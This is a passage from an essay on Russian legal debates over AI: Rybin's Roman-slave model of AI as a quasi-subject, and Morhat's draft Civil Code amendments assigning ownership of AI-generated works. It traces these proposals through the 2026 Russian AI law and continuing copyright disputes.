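For the same reason, one of Uvarkin's complaints does not apply to Morhat's proposal. Uvarkin suggests that the purpose of the electronic agent, as he often calls it, is to make AI equal to human beings. Morhat's units would have only the rights that suited their purpose and capabilities. Gadzhiev and Voinikanis reply similarly to a 2016 study for the European Parliament, whose author feared that robots would acquire a right to life, dignity and even a pension. They say a robot could be a legal subject for only one purpose and in certain legal relations.

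Morhat and his critics also differ little on timing. Morhat saw no need to legislate on personality for the next two or three years. That period ended by late 2021, and in 2026 Uvarkin still saw no practical task that required the new status.

### Rybin's Roman slave

Rybin proposes using the Roman slave as a precedent, though an uncomfortable one, for a robot that can be both a party to a contract and a piece of property. He draws on Durdenevsky, a Russian jurist who wrote in 1918 about "reduced subjects" such as children, incapable adults and slaves, whose position lies between subject and object. Rybin thinks AI belongs in this category as a quasi-subject. Unlike a child, it would keep this status at least until somebody invents a "strong" AI that does more than imitate human thought.

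Roman slaves were property, but owners wanted to use their intelligence as well as their labour. A master could therefore set aside a fund, the *peculium*, for a slave to manage. The slave used it to make deals, run a shop or command a merchant ship, and the benefit went to the master. The slave's creditors could sue only the master, whose liability, in Rybin's account, was limited to the value of the *peculium*.

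This avoids the argument from will, since a human master stands behind every debt, but it does not remove the danger of shielding. If the delivery company's liability for the cyclist's injury were capped at the robot's 200,000-rouble fund, the cyclist would still be 700,000 roubles short. Most of the rules Rybin describes concern contracts, so it is not obvious that they should apply to an accident.

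Perhaps for this reason, Rybin takes a different approach to harm. He favours making the producer liable, because producers control the technology more than users do. In the simplest version, the producer would pay for any harm that an autonomous system caused, unless the victim, a third party or an unavoidable event was to blame. But Rybin then divides "the producer" into programmers, data suppliers and other specialists, and wants liability to depend on what each knew or should have known. This brings back the problem with the drone, because liability is hardest to assign for harm that nobody could have foreseen. He concludes that the question of liability remains open.

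Critics of the Roman model have objected that slaves were people with thoughts and feelings, and that it would be wrong to enslave AI if it ever became a rational being. Rybin answers the ethical objection by pointing to the absurdity of medieval trials of animals. That absurdity is a good reason not to pretend that a machine can take part in a trial, but it does not justify enslaving a rational machine.

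It is also unclear how much the label "quasi-subject" adds. Under the official commentary on a 2005 United Nations convention, computer-generated operations already count as the acts of the person on whose behalf the computer works, so no special status is needed. The label does not determine who pays, either. *Квазисубъекты в киберправе* ("Quasi-Subjects in Cyberlaw"; Chubukova, 2023) includes among quasi-subjects those that have rights and duties but bear no liability, which is nearly the reverse of the European Parliament's electronic person.

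Rybin objects that new categories like the electronic person do not always fit the Russian legal tradition, and he names Morhat among the lawyers who use the term. But an electronic person with a few rights for a particular purpose would look much like a reduced subject. The important difference would be who pays, since the slave's creditor sued the master, while the European Parliament's electronic person would have to compensate the victim itself.

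## Who owns what an AI unit makes: the amendments Morhat drafted

### The gap in Article 1228

Under Article 1228 of the Russian Civil Code, the author of a result of intellectual activity is the citizen whose creative work produced it. "Result of intellectual activity" is the Code's general term for protected works, inventions, programs and similar creations. The author is the first to hold the rights, and anyone else, such as an employer or a publisher, gets them through the author. If a system makes a picture and no human did creative work on it, there is no author from whom anyone could get the rights.

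The Russian Supreme Court took the same view in April 2019, five months after Morhat published his proposals. The court held that an author may use any technical means, but that copyright does not cover results made without creative human activity, such as footage from an automatic traffic camera. Kalyatin and colleagues (2021) quote the ruling in *Проблема машинного творчества в системе права* ("The Problem of Machine Creativity in the Legal System"), a report from the Higher School of Economics in Moscow.

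The gap is easy to hide, however. Chernyshov (2024), in *Проблема распределения интеллектуальных прав на произведения, сгенерированные искусственным интеллектом* (on who should hold the rights in AI-generated works), notes that the court presumes a work was made creatively unless somebody proves otherwise. The gap mainly hurts owners who admit that a machine did everything, because the admission invites a challenge. According to Kalyatin and colleagues, people often disguise machine-made results for this reason by pointing to human participation, real or imaginary.

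### Morhat's two paragraphs

In November 2018 Morhat proposed adding two paragraphs to Article 1228. Paragraph 5 would give the rights to a citizen who makes a substantial personal creative contribution when the AI gives only technical, informational or advisory help. This closely follows the article's existing rule that people do not become authors by giving technical or advisory assistance.

Paragraph 6 deals with results that AI creates "autonomously", meaning without a substantial personal creative contribution from a human being. The rights go to:

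- the producer of the AI system, as the general rule;
- the licensee, if the producer has licensed the system or its capabilities to a person or company;
- under an open licence, the citizen whose personal creative contribution was essential as the basis for the result. If there is no such citizen, the result passes into the public domain.

Suppose a bakery wants to print a picture of a fox in a snowy wood on its cake boxes. In the first case, a freelance designer sketches the fox, generates forty variations with an AI system, combines parts of three and repaints the light. Her contribution is substantial, so she owns the rights under paragraph 5, and the bakery has to buy them or get a licence from her.

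In the second version, the company that built the system leaves it running overnight to choose its own subjects, and one of the pictures it makes is the fox. Nobody makes a creative contribution. The company owns the picture as its producer, and the bakery has to deal with the company.

Alternatively, the bakery licenses the system itself. An employee types "fox in snow" and takes the first picture that appears. If those three words are not a substantial contribution, the picture is an autonomous result, and the bakery owns it as the licensee.

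Finally, the producer may have released the system under an open licence, which lets anyone use it on published terms. A student downloads the system, types the same three words and gets the fox. Unless somebody's creative contribution was the essential basis of the picture, it enters the public domain, and the bakery and its rivals can all print it without asking anyone.

Under Morhat's draft amendments, an AI unit never owns what it makes, even when it has chosen the subject itself. This is more cautious than the Dentons bill of 2016, which, according to Kalyatin and colleagues, laid a basis for recognising an AI's own rights in what it created.

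### What the drafts leave unclear

The most basic difficulty is that there may be no rights to distribute. Paragraph 6 names an owner for a "result of intellectual activity", but Chernyshov points out that Articles 1257 and 1259 also make copyright depend on creative work, and Morhat did not propose changing them. A court could decide that paragraph 6 implicitly protects the overnight fox picture. It could also decide that the picture is not a protected result, in which case there would be no rights to assign.

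Morhat does not define a "substantial" contribution either. Article 1228 currently requires a person's contribution to be creative but sets no minimum size. Suppose the bakery's employee spends ten minutes refining her description of the fox, and a court finds this creative but minor. She might have a claim to authorship today, but under the draft the picture would count as autonomous and her contribution would give her no rights to it. An amendment meant to fill a gap could therefore also take rights away from people.

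The open-licence rule seems to contradict itself. Paragraph 6 applies only when no human has made a substantial creative contribution, yet this rule rewards a citizen whose creative contribution was essential. Morhat uses the same Russian adjective, *существенный*, in both places. Perhaps he was thinking of someone who contributed earlier, such as an artist whose old drawing the student fed into the system. If not, it is hard to see who could qualify, and everything made autonomously under an open licence would enter the public domain.

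A more practical problem is that a lawyer could treat the terms of a website that generates pictures as either a licence or a contract for services. Under a licence, the customer owns the picture, but under a contract for services there is no licensee, so the producer owns it. The draft does not define "producer" either, though one company may train a model, a second adapt it and a third run the website. It also does not state how long the rights last. Copyright in Russia normally lasts for the author's life plus seventy years, which cannot be calculated if there is no author.

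### The choice of owner

Chernyshov takes his list of possible solutions largely from a work by Morhat that must be longer than either of Morhat's 2018 monographs, since the page numbers he cites go up to 201. The machine could be the author, a human's co-author, or the equivalent of an employee whose work belongs to an employer. Alternatively, the work could have no author, or the law could treat the AI as a tool and give the rights to a human. Morhat's drafts combine the last two options, although the owner in paragraph 6 may be a company rather than a human. They avoid the first three, which would bring back the question of the machine's legal personality.

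Each of the remaining options has critics. Kalyatin, whom Chernyshov cites, objects that automatic entry into the public domain would encourage people to invent fictitious authors, and that giving developers the rights would let them monopolise the market for generated content. Chernyshov adds that a public-domain rule could slow innovation by reducing what developers earn. He would give the rights to the user who wrote the request, but only for one calendar year, because AI can produce thousands of works at little cost and long protection would put human authors at a disadvantage.

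In a 2018 article on patents, which Kalyatin and colleagues quote, Morhat warned that AI units able to invent could produce a flood of patent applications. Everyone else in the field would then need too many licences, and whoever had the most powerful units could gain economic power over whole markets. His choice of the producer as default owner is therefore surprising, especially as Article 1228 covers inventions as well as pictures. His licensee rule reduces this danger of concentration, since a customer with a licence would own what it generated, but a producer that did not license its best system would own all of that system's inventions.

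### The draft definition of AI

Paragraph 6 needs a definition of AI, and Morhat drafted one for Article 2 of Federal Law 149-FZ, the general statute on information and information technology. He defines AI as an autonomous complex of software, or of software and hardware, with an interface for human users, and calls this complex a "unit" in brackets. The unit may be a virtual computing system or a cyber-physical one with sensors and the means to act on its surroundings. It must have emulated capacities for human-like thought and speech, learning, self-organisation, self-testing and creative activity.

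Morhat thought a statutory definition should differ from a scholarly one, and his statutory version is shorter. It leaves out genetic search, "self-homologation" and the words "not alive in the biological sense". But it is stricter about autonomy, because it drops the statement that a system may be only partly autonomous.

Russia adopted a different definition eleven months later, in the national AI strategy that President Putin approved in October 2019. The strategy defines AI as a set of technological solutions that can imitate human cognitive functions, including self-learning and the search for solutions without a preset algorithm. Its results on specific tasks must be at least comparable to those of human intellectual activity. Rybin reports that this wording became something of a standard and reappeared in a 2020 federal law, a 2021 government resolution and a 2023 order of the state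 statistics service.

Both definitions mention learning and the imitation of human thought, but Morhat defines a particular thing, while the strategy defines a technology. According to Chernyshov, the strategy's "set of solutions" includes communications infrastructure and data-processing services, which would make it awkward to identify the producer of any one AI. The strategy's definition depends mainly on a system's results and does not mention autonomy. A website that draws a fox only when asked easily meets that definition. It might not meet Morhat's, because it waits for instructions and may never test itself, and then paragraph 6 would not apply to its pictures.

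There is no evidence that the strategy's drafters used Morhat's text, and the similarities are too general to suggest it. Kalyatin and colleagues thought the strategy's definition was too practical in purpose to show where AI belongs in civil law, and that Morhat's thesis gave a legal description of AI rather than a full definition. They call the thesis the only doctoral thesis defended in Russian law on AI and intellectual property, and date it to 2019, a year later than Fedoruk does.

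### How far the drafts answer Grebennikov

Morhat thought these drafts would be enough in this area for at least two or three years, which implies that ownership was urgent and legal personality could wait. This fits badly with his claim that every question about AI and law converges on the unit's legal position, because the drafts largely settle who owns a machine's work without changing that position.

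Grebennikov had objected to the lack of concrete legislation in the monographs because he did not believe the field could regulate itself without the state, now or perhaps ever. The November article does not cite his review, so it may not be a reply to it. But it does propose concrete legislation on intellectual property, with draft wording and the exact places in the statutes where it should go.

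Grebennikov's other question was whether the Civil Code should deal with the new kind of legal personality. Morhat's answer amounts to "not yet". This is defensible, but it means the monograph on legal personality has no legislative proposal on its main subject.

### Russian law since 2018

Two years later, the government's August 2020 plan for regulating AI still left open whether results made with AI deserved protection and, if so, who should hold the rights. In October 2020 a bill in the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, proposed giving these rights to whoever held the rights in the program. The bill resembled Morhat's rule for producers but had no exception for licensees. Kalyatin and colleagues cite Morhat elsewhere in their report but do not connect the bill with him. They object that it would reward a developer who had taken no part in creating the particular result.

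Meanwhile, courts applied the existing rules. Chernousov's 2023 article *Проблема авторства при использовании систем искусственного интеллекта для создания РИД* (on authorship when people use AI) reports that they protected AI output as the work of a human who used software. This gave the same result as Morhat's paragraph 5 without needing it. Chernousov classes the systems themselves as objects. In Zuykov's *Neural Network and Copyright* (2026), a Russian patent attorney describes a growing number of disputes over generated content. It also mentions 2025 press reports that the Duma wanted to amend Article 1259 to secure copyright in such works.

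A much broader draft law followed in March 2026. BGP Litigation (2026), a law firm, summarised it in *Закон об ИИ в России* ("The AI Law in Russia"). The draft would have protected original creations that met the usual criteria, however much the AI contributed. Every AI service would have had to state in its user agreement who owned the output. The draft also divided responsibility for harm among developers, operators, service owners and users. It recognised only these groups and state bodies as participants, which excluded the AI system itself.

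Most of this was later dropped. The presidential council that reviews civil legislation objected that parts of the draft contradicted the Civil Code and undermined the foundations of copyright, according to Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The version that the Duma adopted on 8 July 2026 contains no rules on liability or on copyright in AI-created works. It covers only large foundation models, which are general-purpose systems with at least a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Putin signed it on 26 July, according to Kuznetsov's *Путин подписал закон, закладывающий правовую основу для развития ИИ в России* (2026). It took effect on 1 September, except for some provisions due in March 2027.

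The law requires anyone who offers such a model to tell users who owns the results. The closest rule in Morhat's draft is the one on licensees, since the user's position depends on a contract with the provider. But Morhat wanted the statute to determine who owns the results, whereas the new law only requires the provider to disclose this.

The difference matters if a rival bakery copies the fox. The provider's terms may say that the first bakery owns the picture, but the rival never agreed to them. To stop the copying, the first bakery needs a right that binds everyone, and for that it presumably still has to rely on Article 1228 and the Supreme Court's 2019 ruling. It could well lose if the rival can prove that the first bakery's employee only typed three words. It would have had a better chance under Morhat's paragraph 6.

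The AI law passed by the State Duma does not give neural networks rights. Kulikov and Kapranov (2026) were joking when they wrote in *Госдума приняла закон об искусственном интеллекте*, a report for the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, that a neural network now "has the right", an allusion to Dostoevsky. They explain that the law sets out only general concepts and principles, and that rules on what robots may do and who answers for them will come later. An IT expert they interviewed wanted the law to specify whether the user, the company that deployed the model or the developer pays when a model's false answer causes damage. Denuo's summary likewise lists duties for developers, providers and social media platforms, and no rights for a model.

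None of these accounts traces the 2026 law or the earlier bills to Morhat. His influence is visible in legal scholarship, especially in Chernyshov's list of options.

Who owns AI output remains unsettled. In July 2026 the Duma deputy Anton Tkachev said that copyright was a matter for the Civil Code and needed more work. He feared that strict rules would bind Russian developers while foreign ones ignored them (Mamrov, 2026, *В Госдуме намерены доработать вопрос об авторских правах в законе об ИИ*). By October a working group was trying to reconcile the Code with generative models (Antipov, 2026, *Авторское право трещит под натиском ИИ*, "Copyright Is Cracking under the Pressure of AI"). In November, however, the presidential council considered amendments on using existing works to train AI (Parlamentskaya Gazeta, 2026, *Для обучения нейросетей предложили ввести правила использования авторских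 произведений*).
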